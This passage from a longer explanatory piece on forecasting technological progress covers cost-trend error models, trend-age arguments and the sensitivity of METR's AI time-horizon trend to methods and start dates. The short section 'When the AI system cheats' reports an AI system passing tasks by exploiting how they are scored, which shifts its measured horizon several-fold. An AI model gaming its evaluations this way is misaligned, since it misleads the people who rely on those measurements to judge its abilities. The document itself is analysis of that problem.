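| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

The two sources of error are equal when τ equals m. If the forecaster looks further ahead than her record goes back, most of the error comes from misjudging the rate.

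She also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which may be unusually alike. Estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data and 1.1 for twenty. A 95% prediction interval allows for this by using the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, as it did for the ice dates.

Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of solar panels falls by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. The table applies the formula to a technology that has those values and costs 100 today.

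| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range with 5 years of data | 95% range with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 16 to 226 | 28 to 133 |
| 15 | 22 | 0.9 to 561 | 4.5 to 111 |

With five years of data, the forecast range for panel prices 15 years ahead includes prices near zero and prices more than five times today's. Even with twenty years of data, the range includes a slight price rise.

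Dates are sometimes easier to forecast than levels. Dividing the error in the level by the yearly rate of improvement shows roughly how early or late the technology will reach a target. With five years of data, a forecast five years ahead is typically off by nearly five years for solar panels, but only about a year and a half for transistors. Transistors had a larger K, at 0.24, but their cost fell by 39% a year. In general, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a steep trend does not guarantee an accurate date.

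### How well the formula matched the actual errors

For each past year, Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to the five yearly changes leading up to it and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 out-of-sample forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large.

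The likely reason is that the yearly shocks are not independent, so a bad year tends to follow a bad year. This can happen simply because each figure averages costs over a whole year. Farmer and Lafond added a number to the model for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. They set it to 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the actual ones, and the match was good at nearly every horizon. Estimating the number from the cost records instead gave about 0.25, which was too low to explain the errors. The growth of the error with τ did not depend on this choice, so it is better supported than the error's exact size.

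With the correction, a forecast for solar panels based on 33 yearly price changes gave about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. The uncorrected formula would have given between 1% and 2%.

The 6,391 forecasts also amount to far fewer independent ones, because they overlap and long records supply more of them than short ones. One record, 79 years of US milk costs, accounts for about a fifth of the total, though giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. The choice of technologies may have made the test slightly too easy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through one of those records would not have known to exclude that technology.

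The test included several trends that clearly changed pace, but these changes were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Errors fell when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, roughly as expected if the rates were stable. For these technologies, using the whole record would have produced better forecasts than using only the latest few years.

### Does cost fall with time or with production?

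A forecaster also has to choose what the trend depends on, such as time or total production. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. Another rule combined the two laws. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison as overfitted.

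Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt), and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of wg. The two laws give different forecasts only when production growth speeds up or slows down, and the data contained too few such cases to show which law was more accurate. A forecaster who expects factories to stop expanding therefore has to choose between two laws that fit the past about equally well.

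Using both laws is not much of a check either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a later test from 2017, found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts would cancel little of the error.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws used to forecast them. Using solar data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

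### Guessing a trend's remaining life from its age

Farmer and Lafond's method needs many similar trends to calibrate the errors. For a trend that resembles none of them, some people use only its age to judge how far to extend it, an argument usually credited to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Scott Alexander illustrates it with geysers in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A passer-by who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would be astonished to see it erupt within the hour, but an eruption within the hour seems likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

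Let T be the time since a trend last changed, and suppose that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least another τ years if its total life is longer than T + τ, which means that the share is less than T/(T + τ). The probability of this is also

T/(T + τ).

Setting this to one half gives τ = T, so the median time left equals the time already passed. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 25% chance that the trend will end within the next T/3 and a 25% chance that it will last more than another 3T.

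Alexander applies this to AI progress, which many people date from 2019. With T = 7, the trend's median remaining life is seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. He offers this as a default for people who reject detailed models of AI progress. He mainly argues against the claim that growth must flatten soon because all exponential growth eventually does. He points to United Nations forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and to others who kept expecting the growth of solar power to stall. These are good examples of people calling the end of a trend too early, but he chose them because the trends continued. He also cites air speed records, which did stop rising, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

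Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same answer. After T years without a change, it puts the chance of another τ years without one at (T + 1)/(T + 1 + τ). For a trend that has lasted seven years, the chance of two more is 80%, compared with 78% from the geyser argument. The two formulas converge as the years are divided into ever shorter periods. So the geyser argument amounts to assuming a constant but unknown risk of change, with every level of risk equally likely beforehand. If we knew from similar trends that the risk was 10% a year, this trend's age would not change our estimate of how much longer it will last.

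### Three ways to get a different answer

The walker reaches the geyser at a random moment, but people rarely notice a trend at a random point in its life. Nobody would have drawn Moore's line in 1960, after one year of data. If people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, the median time left falls from T to T/3. For Alexander's seven years, that is about two years and four months. The bias could also run the other way, if investors and journalists look for trends that have just begun.

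The starting date matters just as much. Alexander mentions that AI systems had been improving dramatically since at least 2017, but someone else might think the pace last changed in 2024.

| Trend starts in | Chance of lasting 2 more years | Chance of lasting 5 more years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 82% | 64% | 47% |
| 2019 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| 2024 | 50% | 29% | 17% |

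Forecasters can choose the early date if they want the trend to continue or the late one if they doubt it. They also need to agree on what counts as the end. The number of components on a chip stopped doubling every year in 1975, but it went on doubling every two years and eventually passed a billion. Farmer and Lafond's test suggests that many changes of pace are similarly mild. The age formula gives a five-year-old trend only a 20% chance of lasting 20 more years without a change, yet their forecasts from five yearly changes were still useful that far ahead. Their error ranges already include the effect of past changes, so widening them for the full risk of a break would count some of that risk twice.

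Knowing what causes a trend can override an estimate based on its age, as Alexander accepts. In 1975, when the yearly doubling was 16 years old, the age formula would have given only a 6% chance that it would end within a year. But Moore had much better evidence that it would slow, because he could see that the wasted space on chips was running out.

But experts have also been wrong about limits. Early in his time at Fairchild, Moore showed that wafers wider than three quarters of an inch would yield no working chips, because the silicon's quality deteriorated so quickly. That was true of the silicon crystals of the time, but manufacturers learned to grow better ones.

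The cost of coal power has a firmer limit. Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and coal itself cost about as much as in 1890 after inflation. Power stations already turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel cost. Without cheaper coal, the total cost could therefore not fall below about a fifth of its level at the time, even if everything except fuel were free. If coal power had become cheaper as fast as solar panels did, it would have reached that floor in about 16 years, so nobody could sensibly have forecast a fall at that rate for 20 years, however long it had already lasted.

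## Do short AI trend histories fix the date of a milestone?

Gordon Moore forecast ten years of chip making from five data points. Forecasters now date AI milestones, meaning defined levels of capability, by extending a record that is not much longer. The record they use most comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests people and AI systems on the same software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

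*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure. One popular milestone is a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that a straight-line extension of the original trend reached one month in 2030. Data from 2026 suggest earlier dates, but those dates differ by up to two years.

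### How METR measures a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, which range from a second of human work to less than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR sets the length of each task. Software engineers make timed attempts at it, typically about four in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

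Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the length at which p is 1/2), and β measures how steeply success falls with length. The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated h at 12 hours. With a β of about 0.6, its 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours, so it fails one in five tasks of that length.

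METR plots the systems' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian's data cover 26 AI systems, but forecasters usually use only those that set a record when they came out. The trend is therefore fitted to fewer than 26 points, though these are based on thousands of attempts at tasks.

### The start date sets the rate

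When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for three starting dates.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

Later results have barely changed the two longer trends. Poleg, whose website tracks METR's results file, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

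In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". Getting from 16 hours to the one-month milestone of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. At the three rates, that would take 300, 443 or 665 days, putting the milestone in about January 2027, June 2027 or January 2028.

The starting level is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for this system ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the milestone is 4.3 doublings away at the low end of the interval and 1.6 at the high end.

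| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days | March 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| 130.8 days | September 2027 | June 2027 | October 2026 |
| 196.5 days | July 2028 | January 2028 | January 2027 |

Two of the nine dates have already passed. The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can't show whether the milestone arrived on either date, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

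An error in the measured horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If METR overstated a horizon by a factor of two, the milestone comes one doubling later, which is a delay of three to six and a half months. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the milestone is.

A forecast could reasonably use the recent, faster growth rate, but that rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It attributes the speed-up to the growing share of companies' computing budgets spent on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks and learns from the results. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, because by then that share will be too large to keep growing as it did.

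The blog post also notes that the first hint of faster growth rested on only six data points. A forecaster who picks the starting date after seeing the record has the same freedom as someone following the satirical guide to election models.

### One revision, two windows

A short window also magnifies the effect of errors in the newest measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR little evidence for setting an upper limit.

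Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), also for METR, shows how much a few tasks can change a system's measured time horizon. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of METR's total, most systems' horizons hardly changed, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five related AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop is just noise from using a small set of tasks.

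We can compare how this one revision affects a long window and a short one by drawing a line through only the first and last points of each.

| Window | Doubling time if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | Doubling time if it is at 7 hours 11 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 (35 months) | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (6 months) | 3.0 months | 4.8 months |

The revision removes nearly all the apparent acceleration in the short window but hardly matters in the long one. METR's trend since 2024 is more robust than the one in the second row because it uses more points over a longer period, but it is more sensitive to errors of this kind than the trend since 2019. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

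### Four curves that agree about the past

These dates all assume a constant doubling time. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested that assumption with a method from educational testing that assigns an ability to each AI system and a difficulty to each task. Moss then let ability follow four curves over time: a straight line, which means a constant doubling time; a quadratic curve, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-shaped curve, which levels off.

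All four fitted the past about equally well, including in a leave-one-out test. These are the average dates they gave, with 95% intervals, for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
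| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss uses a 125-year horizon as the milestone because some forecasters associate it with an AI system that can fully automate coding. On the straight line, the chance of reaching this horizon before June 2031 is only about 2.5%, but on the quadratic curve the average arrival date is a year and a half before then. Each curve's interval assumes that the curve is right. Giving all four curves equal weight would leave about a 25% chance that the milestone never comes.

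Moss's dates for a one-month horizon are later than those in the previous tables, partly because his data ended with older systems. He also seems to count a month as roughly 730 hours, rather than 167 working hours. The larger figure adds 2.1 doublings, or about nine months at his estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. Two forecasters who agree on the trend could therefore give dates nine months apart for "a one-month horizon" because they define a month differently.

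His 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.7 to 5.1 months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, that would put a horizon of 167 working hours between about April and August 2027. This range is five months wide, but it accounts only for the scatter around one line fitted to data from one period. Switching between METR's three starting dates moves the forecast by a year.

METR staff replied that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it best. Moss then added the older systems, which made the record more than twice as long. The four curves still fitted almost equally well, so it was still not possible to tell which was right. The older data also introduced a bend that none of these smooth curves fits well.

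The discussion also showed that a horizon at 80% success is much harder to estimate. For a recent system that METR had credited with 42 minutes, Moss's method gave about 5, because he allowed for some tasks being much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR agreed with that principle, but his own estimates for recent systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. Anyone forecasting a date for reliable AI systems has to settle this disagreement first, because 5 minutes and 84 minutes (twice METR's 42) are about four doublings apart.

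### Can growth keep speeding up?

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, prompted a public dispute over which curve to use. Its timeline model allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then take

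D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/0.1 = 10D.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This is true whether the horizon starts at one minute or a hundred hours, so even a large error in today's measurement would not change the date. But the date depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, and if it takes 2% less, after 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

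A year of data would do very little to show whether growth is steady or doubling times are shrinking. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first three take 10.8 months instead of 12. After a year, the horizon is about 32% longer than under steady growth, but METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model, arguing that there was too little evidence for its accelerating curve. Lifland and others replied that forecasters may legitimately rely on conceptual reasons as well as past data, and that using the "least bad" model available is reasonable.

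There is a serious conceptual reason for the curve to bend upwards. Kwa accepts that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. But this argument does not establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. Kwa notes for METR that changing only the setting that controls the bend can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the model from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs. Lifland is right that a forecaster may use such a curve, but if she publishes a single date from it, most of that date's precision comes from her own guess about the bend.

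Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their model and dates. Kokotajlo moved his date later and then moved it back. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026 as saying that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but his date moved by years in each direction within 20 months, which shows that the data never fixed it well.

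### Are all doublings the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 minutes was a much easier step for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's chart shows the two steps as equal progress because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, then fitted a curve relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

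Their curves also predicted success on left-out families of tasks better than METR's method did on all twelve measures. The horizons of GPT-4-era systems, which METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, changed the most. A trend that starts in 2023 therefore starts in the part of the scale where task length in minutes is least informative about ability.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But a milestone forecast depends on those labels, because the milestone is a number of hours.

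The same problem arises with long tasks. A one-month task, at 167 hours, is more than five times as long as any in Time Horizon 1.1, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with length along the same line. If difficulty stays flat between 30 and 167 hours, an AI system could reach a one-month horizon soon after it masters 30-hour tasks. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while ability keeps growing at its old pace. So a forecaster who extends the trend to one month also has to extend METR's relationship between task length and difficulty.

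Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon series on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, for example, its staff found none of the tests useful. AI systems may therefore reach a one-month horizon much earlier on tasks that a program can mark than on tasks that need judgement.

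### When the AI system cheats

AI systems sometimes pass a task by exploiting how it is scored instead of doing the work. In 2026, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the system had cheated.

If the horizon keeps doubling at the rate it has since 2023, it will reach one month in almost 17 months based on the first figure and in about five months based on the second. Based on the third, it had already reached one month. The choice of marking rule therefore changes the date more than the choice between METR's three windows. A forecaster can avoid a later argument by stating in advance how to treat cheating, just as Lichtman could have stated which vote the Keys would forecast.

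### How good are the human times?

The measured task lengths are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates made without timing fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, since some rank that high only because their times were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the newest systems' horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

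There is also the least evidence about how long the long tasks take people. The statistician who replied to Moss said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. If METR's time estimates for the others are systematically too high or too low, the error affects recent systems most, because older ones never came close to solving those tasks. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR could therefore have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

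Repeated attempts can't make up for the shortage of tasks. If an AI system's attempts at the same task were independent, METR's curve implies that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. When a system has solved a task once, it usually solves it again, so the eighth attempt adds very little information. The 228 tasks are not independent either, because they belong to 79 families of similar tasks.

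ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. An error as large as the differences between individual engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version.

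A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the one-month milestone by about five months at the rate since 2023. A 10% error in the doubling time moves it by about six weeks. The trend is much steadier than the individual horizons because it spans a wide range of task lengths, from seconds to many hours, and an error that affects all the systems equally shifts the line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to faster engineers, the long tasks seem shorter than they are, and AI progress has been faster than METR's figures suggest.

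### A month of which work?

Even a perfect measurement would apply only to tasks like METR's. Kwa reports that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If they doubled at the same rate as software horizons have since 2023, they would reach one month roughly two years after software horizons do.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems will replace workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers. The bias in the sample may matter less for the growth rate than Witkin suggests. If the engineers METR timed were all 50% slower than average, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. The objection about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer, because AI companies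 can train their systems on tasks that a program can grade, and performance on those tasks could then grow faster than on ordinary work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI systems. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that the systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's trend had implied. Four months is a very short window, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But his result is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will be able to take over a month of somebody's job as soon as they reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks.

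### An index without hours

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anson Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale instead of measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. No AI system has taken every test, but many have taken several of the same ones. If systems A and B share one test, and B and C share another, we can place all three on the same scale. The method estimates every system's ability and every test's difficulty together. Researchers can replace old tests with harder ones once AI systems get nearly everything right, and a single test has less influence on the trend.

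Ho and colleagues also extend the index to forecast future scores, but an index score has no natural unit. A forecast that the best score will rise by 15 points in a year therefore doesn't give a date when an AI system will do a month of software work. Getting that date requires converting index points into hours, and the conversion depends on the same METR measurements that the index was meant to avoid. Naam criticises extensions of METR's chart that use index scores in this way. The index works better for checking whether progress in general has changed pace.

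METR used Anthropic's version of the index for such a check in a report of 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at the company. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's AI systems had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

That comparison covers only one year, and its result depends on which systems it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public systems could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. He argues that several unreleased systems rule out this reading. Outsiders can't check much of the case because, Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

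The difference between a jump in progress and a faster rate hardly matters for a near milestone but matters a lot for a distant one. Suppose a jump is worth six months of progress at the old rate. A milestone that was 12 months away is then six months away, the same as if the rate had doubled. A milestone that was ten years away is still nine and a half years away after the jump, but would be only five years away at the doubled rate.

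### What a trend offers that elections do not

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can find out that she is wrong much sooner than an election forecaster, who can need decades to show that she does better than a coin flip. If two horizons start equal, and one doubles every 88.6 days while the other doubles every 196.5 days, the first will be almost five times as long after one year. That gap is larger than METR's usual factor-of-two error, so a single year could show which rate was closer, provided METR had tasks long enough to measure the horizon. An AI system that misses the one-month milestone is also informative, because we can measure how far short it fell.

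As Moore did with chips, a forecaster can also look at what drives the trend, such as spending, computing power and research methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI systems. But such inputs are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal system estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's index was growing only about twice as fast as before.

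The points on the trend are not independent. A few companies make most of the leading AI systems and quickly adopt each other's methods, so one new training technique can lift many points at once, much as one polling error can affect all 50 states. This matters little for measuring the average rate so far, but a forecast also depends on whether the rate will change, and the record of such changes is as short as Parkfield's record of earthquakes. Since 2019 the pace has changed perhaps once, around 2024, or twice if the acceleration at Anthropic is real and extends to other companies. With one or two changes in seven years, Laplace's rule gives a 2/9 (22%) or 3/9 (33%) chance of another in the next year, but it doesn't predict whether the pace would rise or fall.

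## How have forecasts of AI milestones from short histories turned out?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated from six years of data that the longest time horizon was doubling about every seven months. According to METR, they also tried a straight line and a curve that speeds up, but steady doubling fitted far better. AI systems released since then provide an out-of-sample test of their fit.

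### METR's first trend after thirteen months

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, the best system 400 days later, at the end of March 2026, should reach

60 × 2^(400/207) ≈ 229 minutes,

or 3.8 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that month, and its 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table makes the same comparison for the systems in between.

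| AI system | Released or tested | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 3.8 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 4.2 |

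The original trend would have reached a 16-hour horizon in about June 2027, so the milestone came more than a year early. Uncertainty about the starting point does not explain this. Even starting from 106 minutes, the top of METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trend would have reached only 6.7 hours by March 2026, less than the lowest plausible value for Mythos Preview.

However, METR changed its methods during the test. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to new software for running them. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. The first three measured values in the table date from before that correction, but all three would still be above the forecast if they were reduced by a fifth.

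METR's new tasks cannot explain the forecast's error either, because the best horizon grew about as fast on the old ones. On the old tasks, it rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 115 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 113 days. By November 2025, the trend was already well ahead of the forecast on both sets of tasks.

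The last two rows are much less certain than the others, because METR has few long tasks and has timed people on only a handful of them. METR also doesn't test every important release, but testing more systems could only have raised the best horizon and made the miss larger.

### Why the faster trend can't take the credit

The doubling time of 88.6 days that METR published in January 2026 looks much better, but METR fitted it to systems released from 2024 to November 2025. That period includes nine of the thirteen months in the test, so the fit was bound to describe those months reasonably well. Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, it gives about 23 hours by the end of March 2026, well inside the interval for Mythos Preview.

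A fair test of the 88.6-day rate has to start from Claude Opus 4.5, the newest system in the fit. From its 320 minutes, the three doubling times METR published give these forecasts for the end of March 2026:

| Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 88.6 days | 14.4 hours |
| 130.8 days | 10.5 hours |
| 196.5 days | 8.3 hours |

The forecast from the fastest rate comes closest, but the interval for Mythos Preview also includes the second forecast and only just excludes the third. Four months was too short a period to distinguish between the three rates.

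*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, uses the same kind of test. It fits METR's trend only to systems released before coding agents became widely used, then compares the line with later measurements. Its forecast ranges come from repeatedly resampling the AI systems, and the study warns that they ignore the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. It also follows METR's rule of excluding systems with horizons above 16 hours from the fit, which removes those with the fastest gains. A trend fitted this way could appear to slow down only because the newest systems are left out.

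### Forecasts that people can now grade

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord used METR's trend to forecast how soon AI systems would do at 80% reliability what they could already do at 50%. A system's 80% horizon was then about a quarter of its 50% horizon, a gap of two doublings, which would take 14 months to close at seven months per doubling. The best 50% horizon in May 2025 was o3's, at around 110 minutes, so the best 80% horizon should have reached 110 minutes by July 2026. It had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026.

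Ord's forecast was only moderately too slow, partly because two errors offset each other. Horizons doubled much faster than every seven months, but the gap between the two levels of reliability also widened. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was tenfold, or 3.3 doublings instead of two.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked its panel how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. The horizon had reached 3.1 hours by May. At the growth rate since 2023, it would reach 3.4 hours in under three more weeks. The panel also expected a best score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. An AI system has since scored 33%, but on an older set of problems, so this doesn't strictly settle the question. The institute concluded in 2026 that its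 median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecast progress that was too fast. Its team later judged that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in a later check the figure was nearer 75%. An event that the scenario places two years after its publication would take just over three years at the first pace and two years and eight months at the second. The team was grading its own work, though the result was unflattering, and the average pace depends on which predictions are included. Over much of the same period, AI progressed faster than METR's straight line implied but more slowly than *AI 2027* forecast.

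Kokotajlo also wrote in a 2025 comment that if horizons were already growing faster, it would be clear by that summer, and that he would then move his date for advanced AI earlier. The best measurement that summer, on METR's original tasks, was 138 minutes for GPT-5, compared with the 97 minutes implied by the seven-month trend. METR's interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the result was consistent with both steady growth and acceleration, and the evidence was weaker than he had expected. Part of the evidence emerged only in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes.

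*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. That period has a year left, but the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 is evidence against the forecast so far.

### Near zero one year and near the top the next

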